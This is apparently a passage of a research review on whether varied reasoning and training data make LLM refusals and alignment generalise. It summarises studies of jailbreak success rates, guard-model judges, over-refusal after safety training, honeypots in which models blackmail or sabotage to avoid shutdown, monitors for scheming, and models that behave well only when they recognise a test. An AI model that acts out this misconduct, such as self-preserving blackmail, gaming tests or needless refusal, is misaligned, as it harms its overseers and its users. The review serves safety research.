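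The table shows attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Type of request | Refusal training, greedy reply | Refusal training, best of 64 | Guidelines, greedy reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role-play | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Coded text | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Rewording | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% |

The average success rate of the four unfamiliar types of attack fell from 61% to 16% with greedy decoding. A single reply after the new training was therefore about as safe as the safest of 64 replies after refusal training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 69% to 15%.

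The models did worse against an automated attack in which another language model keeps revising its prompts. A model passed a task only if it withstood at least 60 prompts. The attack succeeded on 68% of tasks against the smaller model and 58% against the larger one, compared with 96% and 94% after refusal training. If the prompts were independent, a model that gave a harmful reply to 1.9% of them would fail 68% of 60-prompt tasks.

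Giving the model a guideline about fictional roles at test time reduced these rates to 14% and 4%. But the team wrote that guideline after studying the successful attacks, so the result shows how well the model can use a warning about a known attack.

Methods other than reasoning can also make refusals more robust. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training, persuasion succeeded 32% of the time before further training and 26% after training with guidelines. It succeeded only 2% and 4% of the time after training with two methods that act on the model's internal representations.

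### Is it the variety or the reasoning?

Wang and colleagues come closest to separating the two in an experiment on the smaller training set, in which they add the guidelines in stages.

| Training | Plain requests | Role-play | Coded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning from several angles | 2.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| With reflection and safety scores added | 1.0% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
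| With a final reply based on the scores | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning from several angles nearly eliminated successful attacks with coded text but barely affected role-play attacks. The improvement on role-play came from having the model check its reasoning and act on the result. In one example from the stage before the final guideline, the model gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0 but still answered the harmful request, which considering more angles would not have fixed.

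The experiment has no group that reasons from just one angle, so even the improvement on coded text could come from reasoning in general rather than varied reasoning in particular. To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would need to compare reasoning from several angles with equally long reasoning from one, using the same requests and self-checks. They could also compare several differently reasoned refusals of each request with several rewordings of a single refusal.

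Just, Dabas and colleagues (2025), in *DiPT*, add several explicit viewpoints to methods that normally follow a single line of reasoning. They report better reasoning, more stable performance on paraphrased problems, and safe replies to jailbreak prompts. These results give some support to the idea that perspective-taking helps a model understand the context of a request. But extra viewpoints usually give the model more text in which to notice a problem, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with text of equal length.

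The effect of reasoning in general is easier to isolate. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three base models on about 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones, with and without reasoning before the reply. They also tested preference optimisation without reasoning. For each test below, the first two columns differ mainly in whether reasoning was included. WildJailbreak contains adversarial requests, and StrongREJECT here combines direct requests with six classes of attack.

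| Model | WildJailbreak: ordinary / reasoning / preference | StrongREJECT: ordinary / reasoning / preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% / 45.3% / 21.8% | 34.3% / 6.7% / 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.2% / 38.6% / 3.4% | 31.0% / 7.9% / 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.3% / 36.6% / 18.8% | 7.4% / 4.3% / 3.8% |

Adding reasoning greatly reduced attack success on StrongREJECT for two of the models but made little difference on WildJailbreak. Preference optimisation had the lowest attack success rate in every comparison, so explicit reasoning isn't necessary for a large improvement. However, it used a different training set, with 11,179 prompts and examples of responses to avoid, so its advantage may not come entirely from the method.

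Reasoning had a clearer benefit on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models trained with it refused 42.8%, 0.8% and 24.0% of these requests, compared with 59.6%, 36.0% and 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests reasoning helped the models tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones, even where it did little to stop attacks.

### What changes inside the model

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how each method changes the way the model computes a refusal. Using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they averaged the model's internal activations at each layer, separately for each type of prompt. They then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a refusal direction.

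In all three models, ordinary fine-tuning and preference optimisation produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one produced by reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after the two methods without reasoning, but grew gradually across the network after reasoning training.

The team then used activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another, to find which parts of the network affect refusals. In Llama, the strongest effect after ordinary fine-tuning came from an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After reasoning training, the strongest effect came from a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. So reasoning training seems to change how the model arrives at a refusal and also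 add text before it.

Computing refusals differently does not necessarily make a model more robust. Preference optimisation stopped more attacks than reasoning training did, even though its refusal direction was closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The measurements also vary somewhat between runs. When the team ran one preference-trained model twice under matched conditions, the model switched from refusal to compliance on 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

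### Refusals that the model writes itself

Developers often get safety training data from a larger teacher model. For STAR-1, a widely used set of 1,000 examples, a teacher reasoned about requests using safety policies, and a language model chose the best ones. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model being trained write its own examples.

An instruction before each harmful request states that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. A guard model filters the responses, and the target model then trains on the accepted ones without the instruction. The model responds to harmless requests without any such instruction.

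This method is meant to change the model as little as possible. Suppose 80% of a model's replies to some request are harmful, 15% are refusals that explain the danger, and 5% are refusals that suggest an alternative. Removing the harmful replies and keeping the proportions of the others gives 75% explanations and 25% suggestions. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the closest acceptable distribution to the original, because for any distribution r over accepted replies

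KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where p is the model's original distribution, α is the share of its replies that the guard accepts, and p⁺ is the rescaled distribution. In the example, −log 0.2 = 1.61 is unavoidable. Training on a teacher that always suggests an alternative would add −log 0.25 = 1.39.

An even split between the two refusals would add 0.14, so this argument favours keeping the model's existing variety rather than increasing it. UCPO instead aims to increase variety by spreading probability evenly over correct solutions. The instruction to refuse can also change the proportions, so a method that uses it is closer to the original model than a teacher would be only if this distortion is small enough.

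On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 38.4% to 7.4%, while refusals of safe requests rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. STAR-1 was safer than ThinkSafe on one of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, where it led to harmful replies to 3.5% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 26.5% for ThinkSafe. But it led to refusals of 12% of safe requests, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe.

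Lee and colleagues tested whether reasoning matters by deleting it from the refusals but not from the helpful answers. They measured safety by averaging three harmful-reply rates and the rate of refusing safe requests, so lower is better. Without reasoning in the refusals, this average rose from 29.5% to 44.4% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 19.1% to 33.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one, but fell from 29.6% to 27.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Reasoning thus helped some models and not others, although deleting it also forced each model to learn two styles of response.

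The instruction to refuse was important because it produced examples for requests that the model normally handles badly. The team also tried sampling five ordinary responses to each request and keeping the request only if all five were safe. This keeps a request with probability 0.5⁵, or 3%, if the model responds safely half the time, and 77% if it responds safely 95% of the time. Most of the resulting training data therefore covers requests that the model usually handles safely already. On Qwen3-8B, the safety average (lower is better) was 4.5% with the instruction and 21.3% with this alternative, which was slightly worse than the original 19.6%.

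### When refusing becomes a habit

Even when instructed to refuse, the model does not always produce a usable example. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of ThinkSafe to political persuasion, where a model might have to refuse to write targeted propaganda but still answer factual questions about an election. After one attempt, 19.9% of requests had no accepted refusal. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%.

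Training Qwen3-8B on the completed set raised its refusal rate for the targeted political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also cut the average rate of harmful replies on three broader tests from 26.3% to 0.14%. But the model refused 74% of the safe requests in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, up from 2% before training. A model that refused everything would give no harmful replies, so a low rate of harmful replies means little without a measure of over-refusal.

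López-Ávila and colleagues reduced the problem by adding varied training requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless. The requests came in pairs on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Training on these pairs cut wrongful refusals on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The pairs vary the problems rather than the solutions, and they expose a crude rule much as the dice problem exposed the coin shortcut.

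### Judging replies without an answer key

Mathematics problems usually have a known answer, but many replies to a harmful request can be acceptable. A refusal can also follow reasoning that contains dangerous details. Researchers therefore use guard models or general language models as judges. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic judges with the labels of five people on responses to 100 prompts. GPT-4o was the most accurate, matching the human labels on 90% of final answers but only 85% of reasoning. Another judge matched them on 87% of final answers and 63% of reasoning.

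Judging only the final answer misses many cases of unsafe reasoning. On StrongREJECT prompts, GPT-4o rated 25.2% of a DeepSeek model's responses as having unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. Only 1.3% had safe reasoning but an unsafe answer. Safe reasoning usually came with a safe answer, but a safe answer was weaker evidence of safe reasoning.

Yun and colleagues' method samples five candidate responses to each harmful prompt at different temperatures. GPT-4o-mini scores the reasoning and the answer separately from 1 to 5, and the response gets the lower of the two scores. Training then moves the model towards a target in which each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score/0.25), so one extra point multiplies the weight by e⁴, or about 55. Candidates with equal scores get equal weight, so the model can learn from several different safe responses instead of a single best one.

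The method drops prompts where the five candidates score alike, because they offer nothing to compare. GRPO similarly needs mixed groups. This filtering reduced 3,000 prompts to between 877 and 1,565, depending on the model.

Judges matter even more in reinforcement learning, where the model can learn to exploit their mistakes. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four rewards instead of one. GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. Another language model writes guidance for each prompt in advance, such as a list of details that would be harmful. Sun and colleagues call the rewards verifiable, but they are still a model's judgements, so the share of accepted replies that are safe still depends on how often the judge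 accepts a harmful one.

This training raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's share of safe replies on WildJailbreak from 53.2% to 98.4%. GRPO with a single safety reward did slightly better, at 99.2%. But on a test of the reasoning itself, the model trained with four rewards scored 77.9%, compared with 27.3% for the model trained with one.

These results don't depend on varied reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, SAVeR² fine-tunes the model on 100 prompts to follow the same sequence each time: assess the request, identify any harm, justify the judgement, refuse and suggest something safer. None of the four rewards gives the model credit for departing from this sequence. A fixed routine can apparently work very well against many attacks, at least when training also rewards the model for following it carefully.

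SAVeR² also increased over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests before training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training, and rewarding the model for recognising and answering them, reduced this to 22.3%, while the average share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

### The cost to reasoning

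Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics, science and programming, a loss researchers call the safety tax. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, separately on three existing safety datasets. Its average accuracy on four general reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% with short, direct refusals, to 21.1% with structured safety reasoning, and to 40.7% with the third dataset, STAR-1.

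They suspected that the style of the training data was responsible, because other models or people had written it. When they had s1.1-7B rewrite each dataset in its own words before training, accuracy rose to 48.7%, 42.3% and 44.1% respectively, while safety changed by no more than about three percentage points. Rewriting may also have changed the length of the reasoning, so the new wording may not fully explain the recovery.

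Lee and colleagues exchanged training data between models, and their results support the idea that data that doesn't match a model's own style is harmful. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 percentage points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from a DeepSeek model of similar size. Mixing several teachers to add variety may therefore damage other abilities, even if the unfamiliar solutions make refusals more robust.

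SAVeR² tries to limit the damage during training. At each step, it calculates an update direction g_s that would improve safety and another, g_r, that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of g_s that points against g_r. For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−1, 2), the corrected safety direction is (0, 2). This protects reasoning only approximately, because the calculation assumes small steps and uses a sample of reasoning problems.

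The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The average rose slightly for the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters.

The size of the tax depends heavily on how the training is done. With STAR-1, Xie and colleagues measured a loss of 17 percentage points, while Lee and colleagues measured a loss of about three on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and a gain of about three on Qwen3-8B. The models differed, and so did the training: Xie and colleagues updated all the weights, but Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights. Testing varied and uniform safety reasoning under both kinds of training would show whether variety changes the tax.

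## Does varied alignment training carry over to new situations?

A model can do harm even when nobody asks it to. For example, a model with access to a company's email might break the rules to protect itself or its assigned goal. Developers can't train a model on every such situation, so good behaviour has to carry over from the situations they do cover. Most studies of this problem vary the situations, the format of the training data or the explanations of good behaviour. Few compare several solutions to one problem, so they provide only indirect evidence about route diversity.

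### Training on scenarios like the test

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later compared ways to prevent this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.

Three honeypot evaluations tested whether the model would misbehave when given an apparent opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The misalignment rate, which is the average share of attempts in which the model took the opportunity, was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.

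The team blames a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while in the honeypots the model used software tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including stories about AIs that behave badly. In one scenario, the model misbehaved more often when the AI described there had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

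They first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the opportunity to misbehave. Yet fine-tuning on these transcripts only cut the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%.

The team then generated different responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave. The best instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. The team removed the instructions before training, as researchers also do when they teach models to reason about harmful requests. The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in those generated with the instructions. Training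 on the responses generated with the instructions cut the misalignment rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

These reasons appeared in the visible response because the team had switched off the model's private reasoning. The result is therefore about training a model to explain its decisions, and doesn't show whether longer private reasoning would help.

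A model can also show little misalignment in scenarios that resemble its training data but still misbehave in others. Training on the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the team's broader automated audit, which covers other kinds of bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

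### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The team's most efficient training set consisted of conversations, none of them honeypots, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. Typically, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than the staff can respond, so the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The model declines to choose a number because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests finding out why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, allowing fast action where the effects are easy to reverse, and speeding up the approval process.

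Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which users asked for advice led to a misalignment rate of about 1%, matching the result of training on 85 million tokens of honeypots with ethical reasoning. The model trained on advice also did better on the broader audit. This is good evidence that the training carried over to new situations, because the test required the model to act on its own rather than give advice.

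To produce the advice, Claude generated dilemmas based on different parts of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and behave. It then revised the users' questions to make them better and less repetitive, and wrote responses with the relevant part of the constitution in the system prompt. Finally, it compared each response with the constitution and rewrote it.

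| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Honeypots, bait declined | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, all steps (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the questions | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | 19% |

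Leaving out the final rewriting removed nearly all the benefit, even though the questions came from the same process. Varied dilemmas were therefore not enough without responses that were good, at least by the constitution's standard.

Some of the advantage of the 3 million tokens of advice over the honeypots could also come from better responses rather than a better choice of situation. The advice went through the final rewriting, but the team describes no such step for the honeypots. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way would separate the two effects.

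The experiment provides even less evidence about how much variety the advice needed. The team did not train on a narrower set of equally good responses, such as advice about cybersecurity alone. They also did not measure whether the rewriting made the reasons more varied. The rewriting could have improved the responses by adding new arguments, or by making every response follow the same good pattern.

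### Tools that the model never needs

In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept the users' requests the same. The original training conversations covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak with little or no system prompt. The researchers added descriptions of software tools to some of them and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation where helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present.

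The models trained on this mixture improved faster on the honeypots than those trained on the original conversations. The team calls the effect small but significant in the detailed results, but writes in the introduction that the training "substantially reduced" misalignment. The smaller claim seems safer, since the comparison shows how quickly the models improved during training.

This is the augmentation argument applied to safety. If tools are present in only some of the training examples, the model should be less likely to treat them as a sign that different rules apply. But the honeypots also involve tools, so adding tools made the training more like the test, and the gain could come from that resemblance instead of from variety in general. The team changed the system prompts at the same time, so it's unclear which change helped. A useful control would add equally varied material that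 has nothing in common with the honeypots, such as conversations written as letters or spreadsheets.

Kutasov and colleagues point out several limitations of their work. They experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and have no systematic evidence on how well the methods will work on more capable models. Their tests cover a finite set of failures, so Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the honeypots doesn't guarantee that it is safe elsewhere. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and other companies may get different results with different models and training. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards during reinforcement learning.

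### Monitors trained on more kinds of failure

A study of monitors, which read a model's conversations and flag unsafe behaviour, gives a more controlled test of whether variety helps. Monitors also have to recognise failures that their developers didn't foresee. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on a deliberately limited set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested the models on seven kinds of failure that the training set left out.

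They set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag only 1% of familiar safe conversations. A monitor built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, then caught 91% of the familiar kind of unsafe conversation. It caught 83% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, 37% of those involving scheming, 3% of those with hidden use of tools, and none of those with insecure code. The average over the seven unfamiliar kinds was 31%. (The paper's headline figure of 39% also includes the familiar kind.)

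The researchers next added some of the seven kinds to the training data. Training on one kind often helped with another, but sometimes only because the two were alike. For example, two of the test sets involve deception about software tools. To test whether variety helps beyond such similarity, the researchers compared two arrangements for each kind of failure. In the first, they trained six monitors, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any monitor flagged it. In the second, they trained one monitor on the original data plus all six.

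Suppose the six separate monitors together catch 50 of 100 scheming conversations. If the single monitor catches 70, it has learned something from the six kinds together that the separate monitors did not learn from each kind alone. If it also catches about 50, similarity between the kinds is enough to explain the result.

The single monitor did much better on hidden tool use and scheming. The two arrangements performed about equally on most other kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some unfamiliar failures but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

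The comparison may understate the benefit of variety, because the six monitors can each wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, or up to 6% together, while the single monitor is limited to 1%. But the single monitor trained on more data than any of the six, so some of its advantage could come from the amount of data rather than its variety. The study also measures how well a monitor recognises bad behaviour, and a model that can recognise it may still engage in it.

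Feng and colleagues also gave the monitor a second score for how unusual a conversation is. Combining two such measures with the guard model raised its average on the seven unfamiliar kinds from 31% to 39%. But unfamiliar conversations can be harmless, and with one of the measures, the monitor flagged 98% of safe conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for that measure cut false alarms to 7.6%, so a little variety can sometimes be enough to teach a detector that a format is harmless.

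### Good conduct in one domain or twelve

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested breadth more directly, by rewarding good conduct in either many domains or only one. They wrote conversations to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. A test of truthfulness might involve an unverifiable study in medicine, or separating measured results from assumed ones in science.

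These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A baseline model had the same amount of training on standard data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and helpful conduct, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three declines.

The team then trained another model with beneficial conversations only about health. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. A model trained on the other domains, without health and science, also improved on health tests.

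Good conduct can therefore spread from one domain to others, and a large effect doesn't require training in many domains. The experiment doesn't show whether training on twelve domains works better than training on one, because the averages come from different sets of tests. The single-domain training may also have been quite varied, since health conversations can involve many kinds of conflict and many traits.

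The reward mattered more than the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same mixed conversations, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. Varied situations did little unless the training also taught the model what to do in them, much as the advice at Anthropic did little without the final rewriting.

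Some of the gains could come from caution. The model with beneficial-trait training refused 23.9% of requests in the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But among requests that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The training also made the model harder to corrupt. Prompting the models to give bad medical guidance lowered the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained model's by 0.12. Both responded about equally to a prompt for careful guidance. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trained model also kept more of its good conduct than a model that had no reinforcement learning, though standard reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

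### Documents that explain good behaviour

Developers can also teach a model about good behaviour with documents before training it on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues did this with articles about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment, training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The model also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers.

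An earlier OpenAI experiment had a less encouraging result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's older reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose a good action, and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose a bad one. The third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, programming and related reasoning, with no safety training.

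On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests where the model acted by itself, the copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents took many forms, including news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and film plots, so varied formats alone didn't make the lesson carry over. Several things might explain the contrast with Anthropic's result. Anthropic's documents explained a whole constitution, while the OpenAI documents described choices in a particular collection of fictional scenarios. Anthropic's later training also included some safety data. The researchers also suggest that 340 million tokens may have been too few, though Anthropic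 got its results with a similar amount.

A model can learn different rules from the same examples, depending on how the examples were explained to it beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, which expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese examples fitted both rules, like the underspecified data that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

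The same method reduced misalignment in scenarios where a model learns that its company may replace it. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 68% of the time without the extra training, 48% after fine-tuning on good responses with reasoning, and 5% after training on the documents and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 54%, 14% and 7%. The documents discussed self-preservation and why it can distort judgement, so their subject was close to the test's, even though the fine-tuning conversations looked very different from the test.

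The researchers also compared explaining five rules with splitting them into many more detailed ones, in documents of equal length. Both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules, but explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. The comparison supports teaching reasons, but each rule had only one set of explanations, so it doesn't test whether several different reasons work better than one.

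### Bad behaviour can spread too

The mechanism that spreads good behaviour can also spread bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example saying that it wanted power over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues also reported that training on fewer distinct insecure examples produced less of the effect. This finding still needs independent confirmation, but if it holds, more varied examples make both good and bad behaviour generalise more.

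Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the wider phenomenon in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered writing insecure code. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping earlier avoided it while preserving at least 90% of that skill. Any test of the effect of the number of distinct examples therefore has to keep the length of training the same.

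Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow subject can make it misaligned more broadly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, compared with 6% for a related programming model fine-tuned on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work that produced the effect with a single fixed adjustment to a model's activations. So variety in the training data may help bad behaviour spread, but it isn't always necessary. One possible explanation is that such a small adjustment can't encode a rule with exceptions, so it applies everywhere.

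The format of the training examples affects how far the behaviour spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into programming tasks and insecure code into requests for advice. These changes cut the share of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure somewhat overstates the correlation because it uses the layer with the strongest result for each combination, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

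If good behaviour spreads in the same way, alignment training should work best near the situations it covers, and covering a wider range should leave fewer questions far from all of them. The experiment on health data suggests that good behaviour can also carry over to distant situations, but none of these studies measured how far the programming tests were from the health conversations.

Counting distinct examples would also be a crude way to measure breadth. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the most influential ones vary by model.

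Mixing good examples into bad training data can hide the resulting misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt made the situation look like programming, the rate rose to 22.3% with only 20% insecure code, and to 25.0% with 90%. The harmless conversations taught the model to behave well in similar situations but left the bad behaviour in place elsewhere.

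### Should developers train closer to the tests?

Advocates of broader alignment training argue that it should include more kinds of high-stakes decision, each presented in many contexts so that the model learns to ignore irrelevant details. A model trained to behave well only in chat and small tasks might misjudge a chance to escape human control, because nothing in its training resembled that choice. Even a small share of high-stakes examples might help.

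It is hard to know how much breadth would be enough. If situations differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, there would be about a million combinations, and 10,000 scenarios would cover at most 1% of them. However many scenarios it includes, training must therefore teach something that also applies to the situations it leaves out. Broader training could also fail if it conflicts with the rest of a model's training, for instance if the model is rewarded elsewhere for succeeding by any means.

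A more specific objection is that high-stakes scenarios tend to look artificial, so a model trained on them may learn to recognise tests and behave well only then. Some critics suspect that honeypot training had this effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 20% of the time when it takes a situation to be real. Its misalignment rate would be 2% in tests but could be 20% in real use.

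Advocates can reply that more varied and realistic contexts would make tests harder to recognise, and that training on situations unlike the tests, such as advice about users' dilemmas, avoids teaching the model what the tests look like. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a model could recognise tests from what it learned elsewhere.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this with 16 tests based on real conversations or problems that users had reported. The model with beneficial-trait training did better than the baseline on 14 of them, so its gains weren't confined to artificial tests. But its average gain on the 16 tests was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. This may be because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or because the baseline already did well in real conversations and had less room to improve.

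### An experiment with more reasons for the same advice

None of these studies keeps the scenarios fixed and varies only the number of distinct reasoned responses to each. Experiments in mathematics have come closer by dividing a fixed number of examples between new problems and extra solutions to the same problems. A similar experiment on alignment would start with dilemmas where several independent arguments support the same advice.

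For example, a nurse who forgot to record a dose asks whether to add a backdated entry now. The model should advise her to add a late entry that shows when she actually wrote it. One argument is that the next nurse will rely on the record to decide what is safe. Another is that the hospital can't prevent such mistakes if its records hide them. A third is that patients and colleagues have a right to honest records, and a fourth is that an honest late entry achieves what she wants without the risk of being caught falsifying the record.

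Researchers could train copies of one model on four sets of 4,000 examples.

| Training set | Dilemmas | Responses to each dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1,000 | One response, used four times |
| Rewording | 1,000 | One argument in four different wordings |
| Different reasons | 1,000 | Four arguments for the same advice |
| More dilemmas | 4,000 | One response |

The same model should write all the responses, using the same rewriting step and keeping them about the same length. People who don't know which set a response comes from should rate its quality, so that the effects of better responses aren't mistaken for the effects of variety. In the sets that use one argument per dilemma, researchers should choose the argument at random, because an especially persuasive one could otherwise determine the result.

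As in mathematics, the set with different reasons would have to outperform the set with reworded responses to show that varying the reasons helps, and outperform the set with more dilemmas to be the best use of the examples. A fifth set could put all four arguments into a single response, as good advice often does, with the same total number of tokens. Comparing it with the set with different reasons would show whether the model benefits from seeing the reasons separately.

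The most informative tests would use new dilemmas in which one of the reasons for the right answer no longer applies. For example, there might be no chance of being caught, or no colleague who relies on the record. A model that had learned only that reason might change its advice, but one that had learned several could still give the right answer based on the others. The tests should also include honeypots, realistic tasks with tools, and harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

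Detecting small differences will require many attempts. An 80% chance of distinguishing a misalignment rate of 3% from one of 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires nearly 800 independent attempts per model. Each set would also need several training runs.
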